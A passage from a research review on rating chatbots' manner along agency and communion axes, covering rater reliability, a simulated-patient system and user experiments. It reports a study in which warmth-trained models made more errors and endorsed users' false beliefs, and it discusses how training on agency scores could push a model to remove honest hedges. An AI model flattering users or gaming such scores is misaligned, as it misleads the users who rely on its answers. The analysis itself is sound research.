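Standardising matters because people agree with some phrases much more readily than others. Without it, a person with average answers would land at about 328 degrees and look warm-submissive. The comparison group also sets the zero point. In the table, zero is the average adult's self-description, whereas zero on a message scale is a reply that neither leads nor yields, so the two kinds of score don't belong on the same plot. Standardising against the other chatbots in a study is riskier still, because adding one very rude model would make all the others look warmer.

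Eight octant scores do have two advantages over two axis scores. If a rater agrees too much with everything, by the same number of standard deviations in each octant, neither axis score changes, because the weights add up to zero. Eight scores also make it possible to check whether a profile has a single direction. If it does, the scores should rise and fall around the circle like a cosine wave. Smith, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Social Experiences Associated With General Interpersonal Problems?*, interpret an angle only if such a wave explains at least 70% of the variation between octants. They apply the rule to correlations, but the same check would work on a chatbot's octant scores. Peters and colleagues did this kind of analysis with the R package *circumplex*.

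### A questionnaire for a whole conversation

Markey and Markey's questionnaire, the IPIP-IPC, has 32 phrases, four for each octant. People usually fill it in about themselves, in about two minutes, but it also works for describing someone else. In *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners* (2021), Jones, Morrison and colleagues had 39 pairs of men talk for five minutes and then rate each other on phrases such as "My partner reassures others". The researchers combined the answers into octant scores, and then combined those into scores for warmth and dominance.

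Users could rate a chatbot the same way after a conversation. This would measure their overall impression, which may differ from the average of the message scores because one sharp remark can affect how they see the whole conversation. The wording for chatbots should describe only what the user saw, as in "In this conversation, the chatbot reassured me."

Some phrases don't suit a chatbot. The gregarious octant (NO) has four phrases: feeling comfortable around people, starting conversations, talking to many people at parties and loving large parties. A chatbot that only replies when someone writes to it can't show any of the last three. "Speak loudly" and "Speak softly" make no sense for text, and "Do most of the talking" fits nearly every chatbot, because even a meek one writes long replies. Replacing these phrases would create a new questionnaire, and researchers would have to test again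 whether its octants form a circle.

Single octant scores are also less reliable than axis scores. Markey and Markey's octant scales, with four phrases each, had an average reliability of about .64, compared with about .85 for the axis scores, which draw on many more phrases. Comparing chatbots on the two axes is therefore safer than comparing them on a single octant such as arrogance.

### Model, situation, run and rater

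A message's score depends on more than the model that wrote it. The main influences are easiest to see as a sum:

score = overall average + model + situation + (model × situation) + run + rater + (model × rater) + remaining error

| Part | Example | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Every model is warmer to a grieving user | Give all models the same situations |
| Model × situation | One model turns bossy when the topic is medicine | Use many situations |
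| Run | The same request gets a warmer reply on the second try | Use several runs |
| Rater | One rater gives everyone higher agency scores | Have every rater score every model |
| Model × rater | One rater finds a particular model's jokes cold | Use several raters |

The variable model's four scores could come from four situations or from four runs of one situation. If they came from four situations, and repeated runs of each one gave nearly the same score, the model would be adapting to the situation. If they came from four runs of one situation, the model would be unpredictable.

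The distinction also shows how best to spend a budget of 100 replies per model. Suppose the model × situation part has a variance of 1 and the run part a variance of 0.5. With *s* situations and *r* runs of each, the uncertainty that these two parts leave in a model's mean has a variance of

1/*s* + 0.5/(*s* × *r*)

Five runs of 20 situations, the design Contreras used, give a standard error of 0.23. Two runs of 50 situations give 0.16, and one run of 100 gives 0.12. Adding situations reduces the error more than adding runs, but a single run can't show how much of the spread is due to chance, so two runs are a sensible compromise.

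Automatic raters add their own variation to the scores. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to measure it with generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source. The example uses simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. Three rating models score each request five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions.

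When one rating model repeats its scores with one wording, the scores agree at .91 to .94. The reliability of a single score drops to .74 once differences between rating models and between wordings count as error. Five repeats raise it only to .78, while one score from each of three rating models gives .87. The exact figures depend on the variances Kishore put into the simulation, but whatever those variances are, repeating a rater can never average out its tendency to score a particular text high or low.

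### Comparing models when the rater has an offset

A rater's systematic offset shifts the positions of profiles, as it does those of single messages, but cancels out when profiles are compared on one axis. Suppose people would place model A at (1, 2.75) and model B at (−1, 2.75), but an automatic rater scores everyone's agency 3 points too high. Both models' agency scores rise by 3 points, so the difference between them stays the same.

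| | People's scores | Angle | Rater's scores | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 2.75) | 20° | (4, 2.75) | 55° |
| Model B | (−1, 2.75) | 340° | (2, 2.75) | 36° |

The rater still scores A as 2 points more dominant than B, but the gap between their angles shrinks from 40 degrees to about 20, and B moves from warm-submissive to warm-dominant. Scores from an offset rater can therefore support the statement "A is more dominant than B" but not "B is submissive". Kishore makes the same distinction by calculating separate reliabilities for comparisons and absolute levels. In the simulation, a single score has a reliability of .74 for comparisons and .67 for absolute levels.

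Comparisons fail if the offset differs between models. This happens near the top of the scale, where scores can't rise any further, and when the offset depends on something like the length of the replies. If a rater scores longer replies as warmer, for example, a long-winded assistant will look friendlier than it is. Kishore built a length bias into the simulation that raised the automatic scores by 0.23 points more than human scores for each standard deviation of length. The automatic and human scores still correlated at .88, and none of the usual agreement measures revealed the bias.

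The offset between human raters can also vary from model to model. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), four people scored six chatbot versions as emotional companions. One annotator's average score for a DeepSeek version was 1.7 points higher than another's, but the same two people differed by only 0.2 on a different DeepSeek version. One GPT version came second in one annotator's scores and last in another's. Adding annotators could settle such a disagreement, but adding conversations would not.

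Rankings of models are often more stable than scores for individual messages. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored 20 assistants on how well they support users' control over their own decisions, not on the assistants' own agency. Four AI judges agreed moderately to well on individual scores, with agreement ranging from .72 to .80 across the reported pairs of judges. Yet each judge's ranking of the assistants correlated with the main judge's at .91 or higher for every behaviour tested.

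Changing the rater halfway through a study is still a bad idea. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared 34 AI raters on hate speech. The 5,990 comments fell in a similar order whether they were scored only from AI ratings or only from human ratings (a correlation of .92), but the AI raters differed in severity. Those that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to be more severe (a correlation of .52). If something similar holds for the circumplex, an assistant could seem to change its manner from one year to the next only because the researchers upgraded their rater.

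### Seventeen chatbots in 2023

An early attempt to map people's impressions of chatbots, published in 2024, used votes rather than ratings of manner. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two replies and choose the better one. The analysis kept 22,056 votes on English conversations from April and May 2023, all cast before the visitor saw the models' names. The 17 models included GPT-4, the first Claude and Llama 13B.

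The researchers treated two models as close together if each won about half their contests, and as far apart if one nearly always won. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the models on a map that matched these distances. Two dimensions reproduced the distances well (R² = .89), and a third added little.

To interpret the map, the researchers looked for known properties of the models that correlated with directions on it. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning correlated with the models' positions at .79 on average. Ten automatic measures of friendly language, such as politeness and gratitude, correlated at .40. The researchers concluded that people judge chatbots by competence and warmth, as they judge other people.

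The evidence for warmth is weaker than the evidence for competence. The correlation is lower, and no visitor rated a reply's warmth, so the measure came entirely from software. The map could also have two dimensions even if voters cared only about overall quality. Suppose model A beats B in 75% of contests, and B beats C in 75%. If a single quality decides the odds, A beats C in 90%. The researchers subtracted 50 from each percentage to get a distance, which gives 25, 25 and 40 here. Three points on a line would need distances of 25, 25 and 50, so the models form a triangle. With more models, the same effect bends a single scale into an arch. The researchers found a curved relationship between warmth and competence, and some of the curve may have arisen this way.

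Either way, the study has little to offer on agency, which its tests of competence didn't measure.

### Questionnaire answers and users' impressions

Giving a model a personality questionnaire is much cheaper than recruiting raters. A team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind tested 18 models this way. But Gregory Serapio-García, one of its lead researchers, warned in *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks.

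In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how large this gap is. They made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o by instructing each to be extremely high or low on one Big Five trait, using five adjectives such as "energetic" for high extraversion. Each chatbot also had one of five jobs: interviewing a job applicant, helping with a public-service problem, giving emotional support, planning a trip or teaching.

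Each chatbot filled in three personality questionnaires. Then 500 people each did a task with one chatbot, rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire, and rated the experience.

| Trait | Correlation between chatbots' answers and users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .58 |
| Neuroticism | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 |
| Openness | .23 |
| Extraversion | .20 |

The three questionnaires agreed closely, with average correlations of .85 to .88, so the chatbots described themselves consistently, but users' ratings differed from their own. For example, teaching chatbots told to be highly extraverted rated themselves 4.79 out of 5 for extraversion, and those told to be the opposite rated themselves 1.29. Users rated the two groups 3.90 and 3.60. Users did notice the difference in agreeableness, rating the high and low groups 4.10 and 1.43.

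Two features of the design probably lowered the correlations. Only 100 of the 500 chatbots had instructions about any one trait, but judging from the means and standard deviations, the correlations seem to cover all 500, including many that may have differed little on that trait. Each chatbot also had only one human rater, whose biases add noise. Better human ratings would probably raise the correlations, but they couldn't make the teaching chatbots' extraversion more visible.

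Users' ratings of the chatbots also predicted how much they liked the experience far better than the chatbots' answers did. In trip planning, agreeableness correlated with users' ratings of the experience at .71 when users rated it and at .08 when the chatbots did. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the same person rated both the chatbot and the experience, and someone who enjoyed the conversation is likely to rate both highly.

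The pattern suggests that users may notice warmth more easily than dominance, since agreeableness was the trait they saw most clearly. But agreeableness mixes warmth with yielding, so the study can't show which of the two they noticed. A version of GPT-4o trained on the conversations and the users' ratings matched users' impressions better, on average, than the questionnaires did, so text that a model wrote to a user is a better source for its profile than its description of itself.

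### Current assistants

There doesn't seem to be a published profile of current assistants on both agency and communion. The closest measurements cover related traits or compare models only with one another.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) have an AI annotator choose which of two models' replies to the same request shows more of a trait, such as friendliness or confidence. They score a model by multiplying its kappa by the share of pairs in which the annotator saw a difference. If the annotator sees a difference in friendliness in 60% of pairs and picks the model in 75% of those, kappa is 0.5 and the score is 0.3. The method can detect differences that tests of knowledge miss. In one example, several models explain HTTP correctly, but GPT-5.5 is brief while Claude and Mistral use more emojis and bold text.

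Choosing between two replies avoids the problem of offsets, because the annotator never has to decide how friendly a 7 is. But the resulting scores have no zero point, so they can't be used to place a model on the circle. A model with a negative friendliness score may still be very warm if the models it is compared with are even warmer. Confidence is also only a rough stand-in for agency, since a model can sound confident without taking charge of anything, as in "The capital is definitely Canberra".

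*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared models' internal activity when they act as ordinary assistants with their internal activity when they play other characters. Llama's default activity was close to "patient" and "diplomatic", Gemma's to "calm" and "methodical", and Qwen's to "educational" and "meticulous". The paper describes Llama as warm on this basis, but readers didn't rate any replies for this comparison, and a model's internal activity may not match the impression its text makes.

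Research on warmth and competence doesn't fill the gap either. The instructions in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) define competence as a mixture of intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence, and only confidence is close to the agency axis. The human scores in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* cover recent assistants, ranging from 3.39 for one DeepSeek version to 4.11 for Gemini, but they measure how good a companion each assistant makes.

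A direct measurement would take fairly little time. If five assistants each answered 48 situations twice, they would produce 480 replies. Each human rater would give two scores per reply, or 960 in total, which would take a little over five hours at 20 seconds a score.

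## Using the ratings to track a conversation and steer replies

The Münster team built its rater to control a simulated patient who becomes friendlier or ruder depending on how a trainee treats him. According to a description published by NVMO, the Dutch association for medical education, the project is meant to let trainees practise with many patient personalities. The training game by Vaassen and colleagues had a similar aim.

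### From a message to a reply

In the Münster study, the user plays a clinic employee talking to Herr Schneider, a patient whose appointment the clinic has postponed several times at short notice. Suppose the user types "I'm so sorry, Herr Schneider. I'll find you a new appointment right now."

1. GPT-4.1 mini rates the message from 0 to 10, once for agency and once for communion. It might give 7 and 9.
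2. The system turns each rating into one of five states, numbered 0 to 4, and updates its estimate of the user's state on that axis.
3. It updates the patient's state on each axis, using its estimate of the user.
4. It looks up a written description of each of the patient's two states and adds both to the prompt, next to a fixed description of Herr Schneider and his problem.
5. GPT-4.1 writes the reply.

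The system describes each axis separately, so ten descriptions cover all 25 combinations of states. For example, the patient is told to take the lead and set conditions at the highest level of agency, and to answer briefly and without small talk at the lowest level of communion. Pielage and colleagues don't explain how they convert the rater's 11 possible scores into five states.

The descriptions mix the two axes. The low-communion description includes an instruction to "leave the initiative to the other person", which is submissive, and the low-agency description includes requests for politeness and cooperation, which are warm. A patient with high agency and low communion could therefore receive instructions both to make a concrete suggestion and to leave the initiative to the user. The system doesn't record how GPT-4.1 resolves this contradiction.

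### The transition formula

The part of the system that moves between states is a state machine. For each axis, it calculates a probability for every possible next state:

*P* = *dD* + *cC* + *qQ* + *oO*

The capital letters are four sets of probabilities over the five states, and the small letters are their weights, which add up to 1.

| Part | What it contributes | User's weight | Patient's weight |
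|---|---|---|---|
| Default state, *D* | A bell curve around the starting state, which pulls the speaker back to it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Current state, *C* | A bell curve around the present state, which resists sudden changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Earlier probabilities, *Q* | A running record of past influences | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Outside influence, *O* | For the user, the rating of the latest message; for the patient, the probabilities for the user | 0.2 | 0.1 |

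The bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.6 for the user and 0.1 for the patient. After each message, the system also updates the earlier probabilities. It combines *D*, *Q* and *O* in the same proportions as before but leaves out the current state.

Suppose the user's default and current states are both 2, the middle of the axis, and the conversation has just begun, so the earlier probabilities are also centred on 2. If the spread of 0.6 is measured in states, the bell curve gives state 2 a probability of 0.664, states 1 and 3 about 0.166 each, and states 0 and 4 about 0.003 each. Three of the four parts have this shape, and their weights add up to 0.8. The rater places the user's first message in state 4, so the fourth part adds its weight of 0.2 to that state.

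| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, current and earlier | 0.002 | 0.132 | 0.531 | 0.132 | 0.002 |
| New message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.002 | 0.132 | 0.531 | 0.132 | 0.202 |

The system can now choose the next state in two ways. In probabilistic mode, it draws a state at random, so the user has about a one in five chance of moving to state 4. In deterministic mode, it always takes the most likely state, so the user stays in state 2.

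### Two ambiguities in the published settings

Pielage and colleagues write that they used the deterministic mode for the user, but their parameter table lists the patient, not the user, as deterministic. They also leave the unit of the spread unclear. Both points affect how the system behaves, and arithmetic helps settle them.

The table's version can't be right for the patient. A bell curve with a spread of 0.1 falls almost entirely on its central state. The patient starts in his default state, so the default and current parts together give that state more than half the probability. A patient who always moved to the most likely state would never leave that state, however kind the user was. The patients in the study did change, so the text is probably correct and the two entries in the table are swapped.

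But if the user is deterministic, the spread can't be measured in states. However many messages were rated 4, the probability of state 2 would stay at 0.44 and that of state 4 would level off at about 0.34, so the estimate of the user would never move. The spread may instead be a fraction of the whole axis, with the five states at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The curve for the user is then very wide, and the same first message gives state 4 a probability of 0.33 and state 2 only 0.19. The estimate jumps to 4 at once, which fits the researchers' stated aim of following each new message. Anyone rebuilding the system should check the original code, because the tracker hardly moves under the first reading and follows almost every message under the second.

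### Forty conversations with Herr Schneider

Forty people took part in the user study, which was anonymous and in German. The patient began as dominant and uncooperative, and the estimate of each user began at 2 on both axes.

The results for communion were clear. Users were friendly, and the patient's average state gradually moved from hostile towards warm. The results for agency were mixed. At first users were somewhat submissive towards the dominant patient, as complementarity theory predicts. After that, most users stayed near the middle of the agency axis, shifting only slightly towards submission, and the patient became less dominant.

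Some conversations lasted more than 15 turns. When appointments kept clashing and users grew more forceful, the patient sometimes returned to his dominant default instead of giving way. Pielage and colleagues attribute this to the random element in the transitions. In one 50-turn conversation, the user and the patient took turns being dominant and submissive, while their communion rose and fell together.

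All of these results are the system's internal states. The patient's curve shows which descriptions went into the prompt, and the user's curve shows values the system derived from GPT-4.1 mini's ratings. Pielage and colleagues report no human ratings of the conversations, so readers can't tell whether Herr Schneider's messages became warmer when his state did. The study also had no control condition, such as a patient whose state never changed.

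### Complementarity by design

The designers programmed the patient's complementarity, so it is not a discovery. On communion, the system puts the user's probabilities into the patient's formula unchanged, so a warm user makes him warmer. On agency, it first reverses their order, swapping 4 with 0 and 3 with 1, so a dominant user makes him more submissive.

It's even possible to calculate roughly where the patient will end up. Let *b* be his default state, *u* the average state that the user's side feeds into his formula, and *s* his own average state in a long conversation. The patient's earlier probabilities settle halfway between *b* and *u*, because both feed into them with equal weight. This gives

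*s* = 0.1*b* + 0.5*s* + 0.3 × (*b* + *u*)/2 + 0.1*u*

which simplifies to *s* = (*b* + *u*)/2. If the patient's default communion is 0 and a user stays at 3, his average rises to about 1.2 after five messages and eventually to 1.5. This is the gradual warming that the study found, and the formula predicts it before anyone has typed a word.

The patient loses dominance for the same reason. If his default agency is 4 and the user stays at 2, the reversed value is also 2, and the patient drifts down to an average of 3. This happens even if the user does nothing dominant.

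The prompts also instruct the patient to behave this way. The description for neutral communion tells him to be friendly if the other person is. Herr Schneider's role description, which stays the same throughout, tells him to cooperate once he gets a usable offer, suggests phrases such as "Thank you for your effort," and tells him to end the conversation politely when the problem is solved. A patient with this role description would probably become friendlier towards the end even without a state machine.

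Only the users could behave in ways the designers hadn't specified, so only their behaviour could be evidence of complementarity. Their early submissiveness is the best candidate, but they were playing clinic employees who had to placate a patient after several cancellations. Most people would be apologetic in that position, whether the patient was domineering or meek. Without a meek patient for comparison, we can't tell how much of their submissiveness was due to his manner and how much to the situation.

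GPT-4.1 mini also measured users' agency poorly. It matched the human agency score exactly for only 7.3% of the test messages, and its average error was wider than one of the five states. These errors affect the patient's replies too. If the rater places neutral users one state too high, the system treats them as dominant, and the patient's average agency settles at 2.5 instead of 3. Part of his apparent response to users could therefore be a response to the rater's mistakes. The communion results are more reliable because the rater was much more accurate on that axis.

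### Whether users adapt to a chatbot's manner

A randomised experiment gives better evidence about users, at least for warmth. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, had 312 people ask a chatbot called NAVI for directions to an embassy on a map. Half used a friendly version and half used a direct one. Both versions ran on GPT-4.1 and followed the same route. If warmth prompts warmth, users of the friendly version should have written more warmly than users of the direct one.

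The researchers found no clear sign that users had taken on the friendly version's style or its positive vocabulary, and users of the two versions wrote messages of about the same length. Across all the conversations, NAVI's use of some narrower features of language did correlate with users', at .39 for numbers and .31 for personal pronouns, but only .14 for positive emotion words. These correlations don't show who was adapting to whom, because NAVI was replying to the users' messages.

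The friendly manner made people more satisfied with the conversation, which they rated at about 102 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 96 for the direct version. They also found the embassy more often (76% compared with 62%), but this may not be due to warmth, because the friendly version also repeated directions when people seemed confused. A third group with plain written instructions and no chatbot did best.

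Derner and colleagues measured language rather than communion, and asking for directions leaves little room for warmth. People might well respond more to an angry patient than to a friendly navigation assistant. But the comparison still matters, because if the researchers had tested only the friendly version and found that users were polite, they could easily have concluded that NAVI's friendliness was the cause.

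### An experiment on personality and opinion

A much larger experiment used agency and communion only as headings for participants' ratings and didn't manipulate either. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a debatable topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with an assistant running on a version of GPT-5. They varied whether the assistant was extraverted or introverted and whether it argued for or against the proposal. They then grouped ratings of competence and persuasiveness under agency, and ratings of warmth and trust under communion. Only the warmth ratings clearly belong to one of the circumplex's axes.

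Participants found the extraverted assistant warmer than the introverted one (3.42 compared with 3.03 out of 5) but about equally competent. Extraverted and introverted participants rated the extraverted assistant similarly, but introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extraverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of complementarity, in which opposites attract.

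Pairing an introvert with an extravert doesn't test complementarity in the circumplex. Extraversion lies at about 43 degrees, so its complement is warm and yielding behaviour, at about 317 degrees. Introversion, at about 223 degrees, is the opposite of extraversion on both agency and communion. An experiment on complementarity would have to vary agency and communion separately.

Participants rated an assistant that shared their view as warmer, more competent and more trustworthy. Agreement had a clearly stronger effect than a matching personality. When people rate replies for communion, they may therefore score a reply as colder simply because they disagree with it.

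### What a stronger trial would need

The Münster study shows that the system works as software. It can rate messages during a live chat, update its states and change the prompt, and people can talk to the simulated patient for up to 50 turns. A developer can see which state the patient is in and change the weights, which is hard to do when a single long prompt controls everything. Participants later told the researchers that Herr Schneider had annoyed them as a real person would, which is encouraging for a simulated difficult patient. Pielage and colleagues also write that the system influences users' behaviour and so helps with de-escalation training, but they had no comparison to support the first claim and didn't measure whether anyone got better at de-escalation.

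The simplest missing check is to ask people what the patient is like. *Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions* (Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2025) did this with two simulated patients whose manner was fixed, a confrontational, domineering "accuser" and a detached, logical "rationalizer". Medical professionals identified the styles correctly and rated their authenticity at 3.8 and 3.7 out of 5. If a patient's manner changes, raters would have to score individual messages on both axes without knowing his state.

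Other teams have built virtual patients that adapt to the trainee. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed one for nurses in *Adaptive-VP*. The most useful example to follow in a trial is *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), in which the patient reveals more as the trainee shows empathy and asks exploratory questions. Twenty clinicians and trainees each talked to adaptive and static versions of two patients, without knowing which was which. Both versions of each patient used the same language model and character.

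The researchers also checked whether the patient's replies were as open as the system intended. The adaptive patient's replies matched the intended level 65.1% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the static version. The comparison favoured the adaptive patient because the static one had all its sensitive topics in the prompt from the first turn. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the replies, so the check still needs human raters.

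Two results show why internal states aren't enough. The designers programmed the patient to open up in response to both empathy and exploratory questions, but only exploratory questions had a detectable effect on the replies. And when the patient was a guarded woman called Sam, participants rated the adaptive version as slightly less adaptive than the static one (2.7 compared with 3.2 out of 5), though the difference could be due to chance. So a rule in the software may not visibly change the text, and users may not notice a change that does appear.

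For the Münster system, one control condition could use a patient with the same model and role description but a fixed hostile state. A second could replay the sequence of states from an earlier participant's conversation, so that the patient grew warmer at a realistic pace but not in response to the current user. If trainees behaved the same with this patient as with the adaptive one, the live ratings would be making no difference to their behavior.

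Testing whether users complement the patient requires a different comparison. The researchers could randomly assign each user a patient who is either dominant or submissive and either warm or cold, and who stays that way for the first few turns. Human raters would then score the users' messages without seeing the patient's. If complementarity holds, users should be more submissive with the dominant patient, whether he is warm or cold.

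Such a trial would need far more than 40 people. With two groups of 20, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations. Derner and colleagues estimate that detecting a medium difference of 0.5 takes about 64 people in each group, and a difference of 0.3 takes 170 to 180. To show that the system helps with training, the researchers would also have to test trainees afterwards with an actor playing a new angry patient and compare them with trainees who had practised on the fixed version.

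## What two scores leave out about style and meaning

Two replies can deserve the same agency and communion scores and still differ in ways that users care about. Each row below contains an invented pair of replies that a careful rater should score roughly the same (agency first, then communion, each from −5 to 5).

| Position | One reply | Another reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | "I would be glad to assist. Please send the customer a reminder today and request payment within seven days." | "Happy to help! Ping them today and give them a week to pay up." | Formality |
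| (2, 2) | "Good news, nothing's broken. The loop never stops, so add an exit condition." | "Good news, your computer isn't broken, just very obedient. It'll run that loop until the sun burns out unless you add an exit condition." | Humour and length |
| (3, 4) | "What a lovely idea for a café! Start by booking a stall at the weekend market." | "What a lovely idea for a café! Start by raising your prices, because you'd lose money on every cup." | Candour |

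Formality and humour are mostly matters of taste. Failing to measure candour is more serious, because the first café reply leaves out the fact the owner most needs. Rating more messages doesn't help, because none of the scores being averaged measures these qualities.

### "I'm not sure"

The same words can also deserve different scores. A writer may say "I'm not sure" to hand over a decision, or simply to report accurately what they know. The prompts that Pielage and colleagues wrote for their simulated patient contain both uses. A low-agency patient should say things like "I'm not sure, but...", while a neutral-agency patient should admit uncertainty openly and ask a concrete question. "I'm unsure..." is also a suggested phrase for low communion, where it is meant to sound reserved.

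Agency depends on who takes the lead, and a writer can lead while being unsure of the facts. For example, when a user sends a photo of a mushroom, a model might take the lead even if it is unsure of the species.

| | Takes the lead | Leaves it to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | "That's a death cap. Throw it away and wash your hands." | "That's a chanterelle. Do whatever you like with it." |
| Unsure | "I'm not sure what that is. Don't eat it, and show it to an expert." | "I'm not sure what that is. What do you think?" |

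Both replies in the first column should score high on agency. A rater who gives the unsure one a lower score mistakes doubt for submission. A few dozen sets of four replies like these are enough to test an automatic rater for this mistake. The mistake could do damage if a developer used the scores in training, because the easiest way to raise the model's agency score would be to remove its honest hedges.

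Even an accurate agency score can't show whether a hedge was justified. That depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model says it is 70% sure of each of 100 answers, about 70 should be right. Checking this requires many answers and an answer key, so it can't be done by rating a single message.

### Friendly, trustworthy and competent

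Some researchers score parts of warmth, such as trust and sociability, separately. Ayesh and colleagues tested prompts on posts from their dataset W&C-Sent, which pairs each of 1,633 English sentences with a target, either a politician or a group such as women or religious people. Between four and seven people rated each pair for trust, and others rated it for sociability and competence, all on a scale from −3 to 3.

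| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best model, exact matches | 43% | 46% | 36% |
| Best model, within one point | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| Always giving the most common score, exact matches | 22% | 26% | 24% |
| Always giving the most common score, within one point | 58% | 67% | 60% |

Krippendorff's alpha works much like kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Competence was the hardest of the three for both people and models. GPT-4o without examples had the most exact matches for trust, but a much smaller model, BERTweet, did best on the other two after training on part of the dataset. The last two rows give a comparison with a constant guess, which the Münster results lack.

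These ratings describe attitudes towards the people mentioned in a text, not the writer's own stance. For example, one post asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue for the grown-ups. The target, religious people, scores 0 for trust and −3 for both sociability and competence. A circumplex rater would instead score the writer, who is cold and domineering. The model results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would rate a chatbot's manner.

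The dataset also raises doubts about whether separate labels always capture separate things. Scores for trust and sociability correlated at 0.79, although largely different people gave them. Noise in the ratings lowers such a correlation. When Ayesh and colleagues split the annotators into halves, the two halves correlated at 0.76 for trust and 0.68 for sociability. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the full groups' averages then have reliabilities of about 0.86 and 0.81. Dividing by the square root of their product gives a corrected correlation of

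0.79 / √(0.86 × 0.81) ≈ 0.94

Trust and sociability were almost the same thing in these posts, probably because people arguing about politics tend to praise or condemn someone as a whole. A post's overall positivity correlated with trust at 0.72 and with sociability at 0.73. Chatbot replies might separate the two better, since a model can be friendly and unreliable at once, but the test messages would have to include such cases.

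### Competence that looks like warmth

An experiment in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* shows how people's impression of one quality can affect their impression of another. Fifty-eight people each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and one of the same three levels of competence. Participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

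| Change in the instructions | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +1.75 | +0.44 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | +2.83 | +0.40 |
| Competence, minimal to medium | +1.12 | +2.47 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | +0.86 | +2.97 |

Making the chatbot more competent also made it seem clearly warmer, while making it warmer raised its perceived competence only slightly. If the same happens with circumplex ratings, a more capable model could score higher on communion without any change in tone.

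The spillover may have come from the text, though, rather than from the raters' judgment. A chatbot told to be incompetent may write vague, unhelpful replies, which people may reasonably find cold. A cleaner test would show all raters the same friendly reply, except for one fact that would be right for half of them and wrong for the rest. Any difference in communion ratings would then come from the raters. The test should also measure agency, which the experiment didn't.

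### Training models to be warmer

Warmer models can also be less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

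The original and warm versions then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions also included a sentence about the user's feelings or a wrong answer that the user believed.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
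| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so an extra 7.4 points is a large increase. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't match the average in the main analysis. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs (sycophancy).

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, and the change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap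 in error rates to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

Friendliness itself may not have caused the extra errors. The warm rewrites added validating language as well as empathy and an informal tone, and validating what someone says is partly a way of yielding to them. The training may therefore have lowered the models' agency as well as raising their communion. The gap was smallest when users deferred to the model, which fits this explanation because the model then had less to yield to. Nobody has scored the replies on both axes, but doing so would be a good use of the circumplex. If the extra errors came mainly from replies with lower agency, developers could try to train models that are both warm and firm.

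### Kindness, flattery and promises

Suppose a user writes, "Awful day. At least I know Mozart wrote Für Elise, for tomorrow's quiz." Here are two possible replies:

- "I'm sorry, that sounds rough! It was Beethoven, actually, so that's one more point for you tomorrow."
- "I'm sorry, that sounds rough! You clearly know your music, and you'll be brilliant tomorrow."

Both replies are affectionate and might get a 4 for communion. The first is kind, but the second is flattery that will lose the user a point. The communion score doesn't distinguish them because it measures how friendly a reply sounds. The agency score may differ a little, but that doesn't show which reply is flattery, since a flatterer can also take charge ("You're right, so put it down without hesitating").

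Ibrahim and colleagues detected sycophancy by asking each question twice, with and without the user's wrong belief, and checking whether the answer changed. A rater who sees only one of the two conversations can notice praise but can't tell whether the model would have answered differently without that belief.

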